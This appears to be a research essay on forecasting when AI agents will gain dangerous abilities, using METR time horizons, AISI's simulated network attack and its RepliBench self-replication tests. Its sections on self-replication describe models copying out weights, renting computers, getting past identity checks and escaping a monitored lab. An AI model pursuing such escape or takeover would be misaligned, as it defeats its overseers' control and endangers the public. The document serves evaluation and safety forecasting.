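*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats those times as exact, even when few people attempted a task or none succeeded. Allowing for the uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that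 factor would move the start of the window by more than four months. The analysis did not test for the possible bias of METR recruiting more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Modelling choices also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older models, lowering some by up to 20%. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The horizons shrink because hard tasks lower them more than easy tasks raise them. Even this correction moves forecast dates by about a year at most, because it lowers horizons by a similar amount across the whole trend.

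The uncertainty in a single new model's horizon can be larger than the window. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He explained that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the faster pace. Under a constant hazard rate, a model with a 5-hour horizon would essentially never complete the 160-hour operation, while one with a 66-hour horizon would complete it 19% of the time. No one could have determined from the horizon alone whether the window for that operation had opened.

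### Is the pace itself increasing?

A forecaster using the seven-month doubling time in early 2025 would have expected 19 months of warning, assuming a constant hazard rate. At the pace METR now reports, the same rise takes about half as long. If the doubling time shortens again, there will be even less warning.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures for acceleration. They were METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; and two indexes that Epoch built, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data only, scored its predictions for the next six months, then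 added one more data point and repeated. This guards against choosing a curve that fits the past closely but forecasts badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. If the older doubling time was seven months, theirs would be 2.3 to 3.5 months, which gives a constant-hazard window of 6 to 10 months.

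WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that developers had not trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace harder to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Abilities that are harder to check, such as avoiding detection inside a defended network, may not have improved as much.

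Epoch's result is consistent with progress changing pace once in 2024 and then becoming steady again. It doesn't rule out continuing acceleration, since several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well. More recent evidence points towards faster progress in at least one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

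Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the usual reason in the essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: an agent that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader objected that junior programmers who can handle multi-week tasks don't automatically become good at running years-long projects.

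Mild acceleration of this kind would change the window less than the choice of formula does. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the constant-hazard window would shrink from about 10 months to 9, and the Weibull window (*k* = 0.6) from 16 months to 14.

### Progress arrives one release at a time

So far the calculation has treated the horizon as growing a little every day, but testers see it move only when a new model appears. A large enough jump between two models can take the success rate through most of the window at once. The table shows how one release changes a 1% success rate, for two sizes of jump.

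| Jump in 50% horizon | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 7.3-fold | 53% | 25% | 7% |

With 2.2-fold jumps and a constant hazard rate, success goes from 1% to 12%, then 39%, then 65%. The two models in between succeed often enough for a modest test to detect their successes. At 3.6 months per doubling, jumps of this size would come about every four months. A single 7.3-fold jump at a constant hazard rate leaves no model in between. Under the other two formulas, the same jump leaves the success rate well below 50%, so whether one large jump skips the warning also depends on the shape of the curve.

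Most recent jumps have been closer to the smaller figure. On Lee's numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Greenblatt had thought it possible that heavier training on checkable tasks would push horizons to eight hours by August 2025. That didn't happen, and he observed no very large jumps in progress that year, even though several developers had completed much bigger training runs.

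The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is an older exception. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about 4 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, that eightfold increase is enough to raise the success rate on a task from 1% to 56%. It shows that a jump this large is possible between successive generations from one developer, though it happened on tasks that take people minutes. Investment in the field was also far lower then, so another such jump should be less likely now if Christiano is right that sudden jumps belong to fields with little investment.

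METR's chart can also exaggerate a jump, because two neighbouring points may have an untested model between them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR skips some releases and measures others long after they come out.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The 7.3-fold figure comes from an estimated improvement of 2.86 doublings between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. That would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. If the estimate is right, the largest recent jump was big enough to skip the constant-hazard window.

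The 87-hour horizon, however, is an estimate rather than a measurement. It starts from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses some internal benchmarks. Anthropic calculated how much faster its models' scores rose after a chosen starting point than before it. The pace was 1.86 times the earlier one with Opus 4.5 as the starting point, and 4.28 times with Opus 4.6. The estimate uses the higher figure, which depends almost entirely on the gap between two models. At that pace, two months equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress, or 2.86 doublings at one every three months. But Mythos Preview scored only about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which is roughly six months of ordinary progress and would give two doublings.

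Other conversions give smaller jumps. Todd used the past relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's results to predict a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6. He noted that 40 hours is beyond the range METR can measure, since its longest task takes 30 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Eight points would then be 1.6 doublings, or a threefold jump, although the rule may not apply to Anthropic's version of the index.

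METR's own figure for the 50% horizon was "at least 16 hours". The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported METR's caution that measurements at that length are noisy. Sixteen hours would be only a third longer than the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but because it is a lower bound, it does not confirm or rule out the larger estimates.

The 80% horizon is more informative because it falls well within the range of METR's tasks. Todd put it at about one hour for Opus 4.6 and predicted six hours for Mythos Preview, but the METR chart that Naam reproduces shows four hours for Mythos Preview. That is a fourfold increase over Opus 4.6, or two doublings. However, results on the longest tasks also affect the 80% horizon through the fitted curve.

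The amount of warning depends heavily on which of these readings is right. Under a constant hazard rate, the success rate on a task that Opus 4.6 completed 1% of the time would have risen to 3% with METR's minimum, 20% with Todd's 50% horizons, 32% with the fourfold jump, and 53% with the 2.86 doublings. The fourfold figure is the one best described as a measurement. With that jump, testers would have had one model that clearly had the ability but did not yet usually succeed.

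Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. A developer cannot repeat such an increase every two months, and Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. A one-off increase can still bring forward several months of expected progress. If it happens when the success rate for a dangerous ability is 1%, the warning lasts only as long as the gap between the two releases, which was two months here.

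## When one step blocks the whole task

A time horizon describes an agent's average success over many tasks. A forecaster worried about one operation also needs to know which steps are hard, because nearly all the difficulty may be in a single step. The case that agents will become able to do a task suddenly is strongest for tasks with one such step.

Suppose a task has 32 necessary steps. An agent gets each of 31 steps right 99% of the time, but the blocking step only 1% of the time, so it completes the task in 0.7% of its runs (0.99³¹ × 0.01). If the next model gets the blocking step right 80% of the time and is no better at the other steps, it completes the task in 59% of its runs.

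Finer-grained measures may provide little warning of this. In the table, the seventeenth step blocks the task, and a run ends at the agent's first mistake.

| Reliability on the other 31 steps | Reliability on the blocking step | Average step reliability | Average steps completed | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 94.0% | 12.6 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 95.9% | 14.8 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 96.8% | 16.0 | 1.0% |
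| 99% | 80% | 98.4% | 24.8 | 59% |

Over the first three rows, the error rate on ordinary steps falls by a factor of thirty, but average step reliability rises by less than three percentage points. The number of steps completed levels off at about 16 because almost no run gets past step 17. One more improvement would be enough for the agent to succeed more often than not, but a tester who saw the plateau might conclude that progress had stalled.

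With two blocking steps at 1% each, the agent completes 0.007% of its runs. Raising one of them to 80% brings success to only 0.6%, which still looks like constant failure. Raising the other to 80% as well brings it to 47%. The visible jump in success therefore comes when the last blocking step improves, even if the others improved long before.

### Why a single step might give way quickly

In the first example, end-to-end success is always 73% of the blocking step's reliability. If that reliability rose from 1% to 10%, 40% and 80% over successive models, success would rise from 0.7% to 7%, 29% and 59%, which would give warning. Success would jump suddenly only if the agent mastered the step suddenly. Christiano argues that somebody will first build a slightly worse version, and his argument applies to a single step as well as to a whole task.

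Models can quickly go from failing a step to completing it if the step depends on a skill they lack altogether. METR noted in January 2026 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and gave poor perception as one reason. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. If poor perception were the only cause, a single model with good perception might close the whole gap at once. The real gain would probably be smaller, because METR gave perception only as an example.

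An agent can also get past the blocking step without a new model. If it can retry the step within a run without penalty, and each try has an independent 1% chance of working, 160 tries give it an 80% chance of getting through. Someone who paid for the extra computing could raise the same agent's success rate on the whole task from 0.7% to 59%.

The opposing view is that agents mostly have the skills they need but lose track of the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, and that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. But blocking steps could also make success fall with task length, because a longer task has more places for one to occur. If every hour of work had the same chance of containing a step the agent could never do,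 success would fall exactly as it does under a constant hazard rate.

On that reading, a 1% success rate on four-week tasks means that the agent can reliably do one such task in a hundred and cannot do the other 99 at all. At the current pace, the average would still take about ten months to rise from 1% to 50%. But any one task would go from impossible to easy as soon as the agent could do the last step blocking it, so the forecaster could not use the average to predict when the agent would become capable of the operation they care about.

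### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The best-documented test of a long dangerous task is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI grouped its 32 steps into nine milestones so that testers could score partial progress towards the final goal, extracting data from a protected database.

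In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, two equally good versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Another developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon became the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

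Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed runs stopped after about 18 steps on average, less than two steps further than Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four-fifths of the rise from that average to Mythos Preview's 22 came from the complete runs. The average rose mainly because the model had begun to finish the task, so it provided little advance warning of that success.

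A single barrier just past the halfway point would produce roughly these numbers. Suppose both models always completed the first 17 steps, but Opus 4.6 never completed the next one, while Mythos Preview completed it in three runs out of ten and finished the task in those three. Their averages would be 17 and 21.5 steps, close to the 16 and 22 that AISI measured.

The results fit less well with the assumption that every step is equally difficult. An agent with the same reliability at every step and a 30% success rate would complete an average of only 12 steps in its failed runs, whereas Mythos Preview averaged 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts. An agent with that average and constant step reliability would be expected to finish about two, and would finish none about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6's failures alone are therefore weak evidence, but both comparisons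 suggest that the later part of the attack contains harder steps.

It is less clear whether one step or several held the models back. A cluster of hard steps would fit the averages as well as a single barrier, and an average of 18 could come from some runs that stopped at step 10 and others that stopped at step 26. AISI also found that models kept making progress as it raised the token budget, so some failed runs may have ended because they ran out of tokens, not because the model was stuck.

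Opus 4.6's results still gave some warning, since a model that gets halfway through a corporate attack deserves attention. Its ten failures in ten attempts were weaker evidence of safety than they looked, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all ten about a third of the time. The announcement of Mythos Preview came only two months after the release of Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above AISI's earlier trends.

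AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows more clearly how one obstacle can hide an ability. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so AISI concluded that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed both simulations. The model may have gained the ability to attack industrial systems between the two versions, or the first version may have had that ability but never reached the point where it could use it.

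### Many parts of self-replication, and a few missing ones

AISI separately tested the abilities an agent would need to sustain itself outside its developer's control. RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting the model up on new computers, and staying on those computers. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Each task starts from a prepared position, so AISI can test whether a model can install a copy of itself even if the model cannot obtain money.

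Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running for a long time. AISI judged that none of the five was a credible threat, but that the full ability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human help.

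The result of 15 families out of 20 was further from the full ability than it sounds. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. That may be enough for renting a computer, where a failed attempt has few consequences, but it isn't enough for a first escape from a monitored laboratory, where the agent may get only one attempt. On the other hand, the agent doesn't need every family. It needs only one way of earning money, so failing at several others may not matter.

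Compared with the network attack, the record here looks more like several different kinds of obstacles than a single barrier. Better planning and error repair might help copies survive longer. But an identity check depends partly on the outside world, and it stops being an obstacle if a person lends the agent an identity or a provider does not ask for one. No capability test would detect that change, because the model would be the same.

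### Judgement as the missing step in AI research

In automated AI research, the step most likely to block the whole task is judgement without fast feedback, such as deciding which line of research to pursue. An agent can find out within hours whether a change made a small model train faster, but a poor choice of direction may take months to show. Slow or unclear feedback is also one reason developers find it hard to train models for such work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

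The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models may still be improving despite these failures. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Even so, the improvement is the kind of precursor that Christiano's view predicts. But the scale is too coarse to show whether a model now has a good idea once in a hundred attempts or once in five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks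 to remain difficult to establish.

Designing an evaluation is also closer to a researcher's work than scoring philosophy is. A model could judge philosophical arguments poorly and still choose good machine-learning experiments, so the evaluation-design result is better evidence about automated research.

Records of real work show that agents are better at some kinds of task than others, but no single step clearly blocks them. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models for users. None of these rates is near 1%, but they cover only work that people chose to give to agents, which leaves out much of the judgement about what to work on. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI,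 far below what benchmark trends suggest. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which could mean one missing skill or hundreds of small obstacles.

When agents can't do one step of a company's research, a person can do it, so the step limits the project's speed but need not make it fail. If judgement is a fifth of the work and people still do all of it, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if agents do everything else instantly. Once agents could do the judging too, that limit would disappear, and research might speed up abruptly even though the agents had improved at only one part of it.

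The most direct evidence on whether such a limit exists is not public. METR studied research at Anthropic and concluded that AI was probably behind most of the company's recent acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI), METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close judgement is to limiting the pace.

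### Supplying the step

Testers can measure what an agent does after a blocking step by giving it the result of that step. They save the test environment just before the step, put in the result a successful agent would have obtained, and let the run continue. In a cyber test, this might mean giving the agent access to the next machine. In a research test, an experienced researcher might choose the question and leave the agent to design, run and interpret the experiments.

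The method can distinguish agents that look identical on the whole task. Each of these three completes about 0.7% of its runs.

| Where the difficulty lies in 32 steps | Whole task | Hardest step supplied | Two hardest steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 1%, the rest at 99% | 0.7% | 73% | 74% |
| Two steps at 10%, the rest at 99% | 0.7% | 7% | 74% |
| Every step at 85.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

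The first agent needs only one improvement to usually succeed, and a few dozen runs with the step supplied would show this. The second needs two improvements. The third has to get better at everything, so scoring ordinary steps should make its progress easier to track. Without this test, a forecaster would have no reason to expect the three agents to develop differently.

Once testers have found the blocking step, they can also test it alone by starting hundreds of short runs from the saved position. If the current agent gets past the step in 1% of runs and the next model does so in 5%, the increase is a precursor, even though end-to-end success has risen only from 0.7% to about 4%. The argument that autonomy will arrive suddenly is much weaker when people know which step to watch. It remains strong if nobody has looked for the step, or if testing it requires months of feedback.

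Some existing tests already work this way. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the simulated network, told it to attack, and left out active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. The model succeeded three times in ten under these conditions, but AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In OpenAI's figures for research, too, people usually decide what needs doing. The agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which suggests that they are quickly getting better at the work around that human judgement.

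An agent that often succeeds when the missing step is supplied can already be dangerous, because a criminal who can do that step could work with it to complete the task. AISI makes the same point about human help with self-replication. When the threat is a criminal working with an agent, the 73% in the table is the relevant figure, and it would be a mistake to wait until the agent can do the step alone.

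The result can be too optimistic, because supplying the correct answer removes the false beliefs and long record of errors that an agent might have carried into the rest of the task after struggling with the step. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. The result can also be too pessimistic, because an agent may learn things about the network or the experiment while solving the step that it needs later, and the answer alone doesn't include them.

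The most serious gap is that testers choose the step based on how they would do the task themselves, and an agent may find a route they did not foresee. Suppose it still gets through the blocking step only 1% of the time but gets around it in 30% of the remaining runs. End-to-end success rises from 0.7% to about 22%, while the test of the step alone shows no change. Testers therefore still need to do some complete runs without supplying anything to the agent, and to read closely any run that gets further than the blocking step should allow.

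## Measures that move before the success rate does

Testing a blocking step on its own gives a score that can rise long before an agent finishes the task, but someone has to identify the step first. Forecasters would like proxy measures that don't require this. A good proxy has to move early, while the success rate is still near zero, and smoothly enough that forecasters can roughly predict the next model's score from past ones. They also have to know beforehand how the proxy relates to end-to-end success. Otherwise a rise might mean that success is one model away or five, which was the problem with the average number of steps completed in AISI's simulated network attack.

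### Sudden gains and smooth scores

The dispute over such measures began with language models that were not acting as agents. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects such as history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

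Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, show how easily people misread a flat score. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later got PaLM above chance by scaling it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

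Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% across three model sizes. The share of fully correct answers seems to jump, from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the three researchers found this pattern in addition problems, where larger models got more of the digits right.

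Wei and colleagues had earlier measured how much probability models gave to the correct answer on six tasks with sudden gains. This probability rose with model size even among small models whose answers still scored at or near chance, but the rise did not let them predict the size at which the ability would appear. They added that compounding cannot be the full explanation, because some jumps occur on tasks where the model only picks one of a few labels.

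Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that discontinuities can persist under continuous scoring. When developers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over the runs may then rise gradually with size even though no single model has partial ability. A developer usually trains a frontier model only once at full scale, so a smooth average over many runs would be weak evidence that its own model will gain the ability gradually.

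### Why a smooth score may still forecast badly

Finding, after the fact, a score that rose smoothly before the success rate jumped does not show that anyone could have forecast the jump. A researcher who knows when an ability appeared can try many scores and keep one that rises steadily towards that point. In a fair test, researchers choose the score and the forecasting formula first, then check the forecast against a new model.

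Even the right score has to be forecast very precisely to predict success on long tasks. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have a step reliability of 99.7%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, which would be an excellent forecast. On a 1,000-step task, the compounding formula gives a success rate of 0.7% at the bottom of that range, 5% in the middle and 37% at the top.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines another source of error. Using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, the paper measures how closely each question's score followed the computing power used in training. For about 90% of questions on one test, ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. Adjusting that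 probability for the probabilities of the other listed answers reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% will choose it if three wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one wrong answer has all of the remaining 60%. Larger models often gave more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones, and the amount on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which is more continuous than accuracy, but it did not restore the lost predictability, so continuous scoring is not enough even on short questions.

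An agent presumably faces the same difficulty at each step, when it must choose between the right command and a plausible wrong one. But the experiment used fixed lists of answers, so it cannot show how large the effect is when an agent can take any action.

### How probable is a known solution?

The score that followed computing power most closely could serve as a proxy. To use it on a long task, a tester would take the record of a successful run, perhaps by a human expert, and calculate the probability a model assigns to each action in it. This takes far less computation than running an agent for hours, and it produces a score even for models that would never finish the task.

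A long task can have many correct routes, so a model may give a low probability to the expert's route because it would take another one that works just as well. The model also reads each step after a history with no mistakes, whereas a real agent has to continue from its own errors, which Sinha and colleagues found can cause more of them. The evidence that this score moves smoothly comes from short questions with one right answer, so a forecaster would have to establish separately how the score relates to end-to-end success for agents.

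An agent's uncertainty about its own actions is a less promising measure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty measure on long research tasks, both for recognising failure at the end of a run and for predicting it earlier. It concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure. A confident start is therefore poor evidence that an agent is close to being able to complete a long task.

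### From a general score to an agent's success

Another approach is to predict a model's success at a particular task from its general ability. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed it in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Researchers normally find a scaling law by training one kind of model at many sizes, which few can afford. Ruan's team instead used about 100 public models. Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers capture most of the differences between them. The team fitted S-shaped curves relating those numbers to success at a particular task, and reported that simpler tests could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents.

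For example, suppose a model with a general score of 110 completes a task 2% of the time, and its successor, with a score of 120, completes it 8% of the time. On a logistic curve, each ten-point increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, here 4.3. The forecast success rate would then be 27% for a model with a score of 130 and 61% for one with a score of 140.

The forecast depends heavily on the first few successes. If the weaker model's true rate was 1% instead of 2%, the factor is 8.6 and the forecasts become 43% and 87%. If no model has completed the task, the forecaster can't fit a slope and has to use one from an easier task.

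In 2025, forecasters compared six versions of this idea. The simplest predicted a test score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general measure, such as an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons between models, and then converted it into a test score. The forecasters projected that by early 2026 ordinary agents would solve 55% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and agents with strong elicitation would solve 85%.

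The higher forecast was about four percentage points above the 80.9% that the unofficial *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* lists for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a good result for a forecast made roughly a year ahead, but predicting this score was easier than warning of a new ability, because agents could already solve many of these problems when the forecasters made it. A curve can be accurate in the middle and badly wrong near zero, where a forecast must be accurate to warn of a new ability. The two projections also differed by thirty points depending on elicitation, so a forecaster who did not know how hard a developer or a criminal would work to get the best from a model would have been much less certain than the four-point error suggests.

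### Training a weaker model on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, lets weaker models do tasks at which they would otherwise only guess. They varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to how this changed the capability a model needed to do the task. From the curve, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to do it without fine-tuning.

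The researchers tested the method on four standard language tests, which included school-level mathematics and common-sense questions. In some cases, using only small models, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, such a prediction would give up to a year's notice. However, the method did not predict this accurately in every case, and none of the four tests involved a long task with tools.

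On agent tasks, the method needs examples of success, which are expensive to produce for a four-week cyber operation. It should be more practical for a single blocking step, because each example is short. The result would also need careful handling. If fine-tuning gives today's model the dangerous ability, the result reveals a present danger as well as giving a forecast, because anyone who can fine-tune that model may be able to do the same.

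### Short questions in place of agent runs

Full agent tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the scores of 14 recent models on four agent benchmarks. Three cover software work, and the fourth, GAIA, consists of questions that require browsing and other tools. For each benchmark, the team searched 19 ordinary tests for the 100 questions whose scores best tracked the benchmark scores, then fitted a formula to predict one from the other. To check the method, they left out one model at a time, built the formula from the other 13 and predicted the missing score.

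The method's average error was 3.8 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA. When comparing two models, it correctly identified the better agent 84% of the time. At the prices Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 short questions cost at most $12, while running the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600.

An error of 3.8 points is large for warning purposes. A predicted success rate of 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 6%, and much of the warning window may lie in that range. The models held out for the check also came from the same period as the rest, so it did not test whether the formula can predict a later, stronger generation. Song and colleagues caution that errors may grow for models unlike those in their sample. The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because the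 method ranked models less well there than on any other benchmark. This suggests that the models' scores were close together, so even a rough guess would have been near the truth.

Of the 100 questions the formula uses to predict performance on SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, even though SWE-bench Verified contains only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those no longer separated strong models from weaker ones, while the image questions did. But a developer could improve a model's vision without making it any better at fixing software, and the formula would then predict progress that had not happened.

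*Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts results on individual coding tasks rather than whole benchmarks. It gives one ability score to the language model and another to the scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools and runs its loop. Adding the two scores was enough to make the predictions, without a term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together. If that also holds for dangerous tasks, a tester could estimate how a new model would perform in the best available scaffold before anyone has combined them. But the method predicted difficulty better when it had the existing code, the tests and a correct solution as well as the problem description, and no correct solution exists for an operation that nobody has completed.

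### If only the ordering of models is real

A deeper objection to forecasts from general scores is that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody can say whether going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark takes as much improvement as going from 80% to 90%. The scores may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are.

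Combining many tests into one index does not remove the problem. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with this probability, where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *a* is 1, going from 50% to 73% on a question and going from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of ability. Those units are equal only because the formula makes them so. A different S-shaped curve might fit the answers about as well and space the models differently, while leaving their order almost unchanged. Epoch also rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, but this does not give the points a meaning.

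Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit of work but not of ability. People often need many times longer for a task that is only somewhat harder. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The objection also weakens the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models. If those tests separate models more sharply than older ones did, steady progress would look faster on an index that includes them. METR's tasks could have a similar effect, because models had by then mastered most of the very short ones and were moving to longer ones, where small gains in reliability compound. The two measures may therefore share a distortion,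 which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, though the data are also consistent with a real acceleration.

The choice of scale can change a forecast by years. Suppose an agent's horizon goes from 5 to 10 hours in four months, and the dangerous task takes 160 hours. These two measurements fit both a gain of 5 hours every four months and a doubling every four months. The horizon would reach 160 hours in ten years if it kept gaining 5 hours, but in 16 months if it kept doubling.

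The track record can help forecasters choose between them. Epoch's method of fitting curves to earlier models' results and testing them on later models can show that a trend on a given scale forecasts well, even if the scale's units mean nothing. The forecaster then relies on a regularity in past results, which could fail if developers change how they train models or testers change what they measure.

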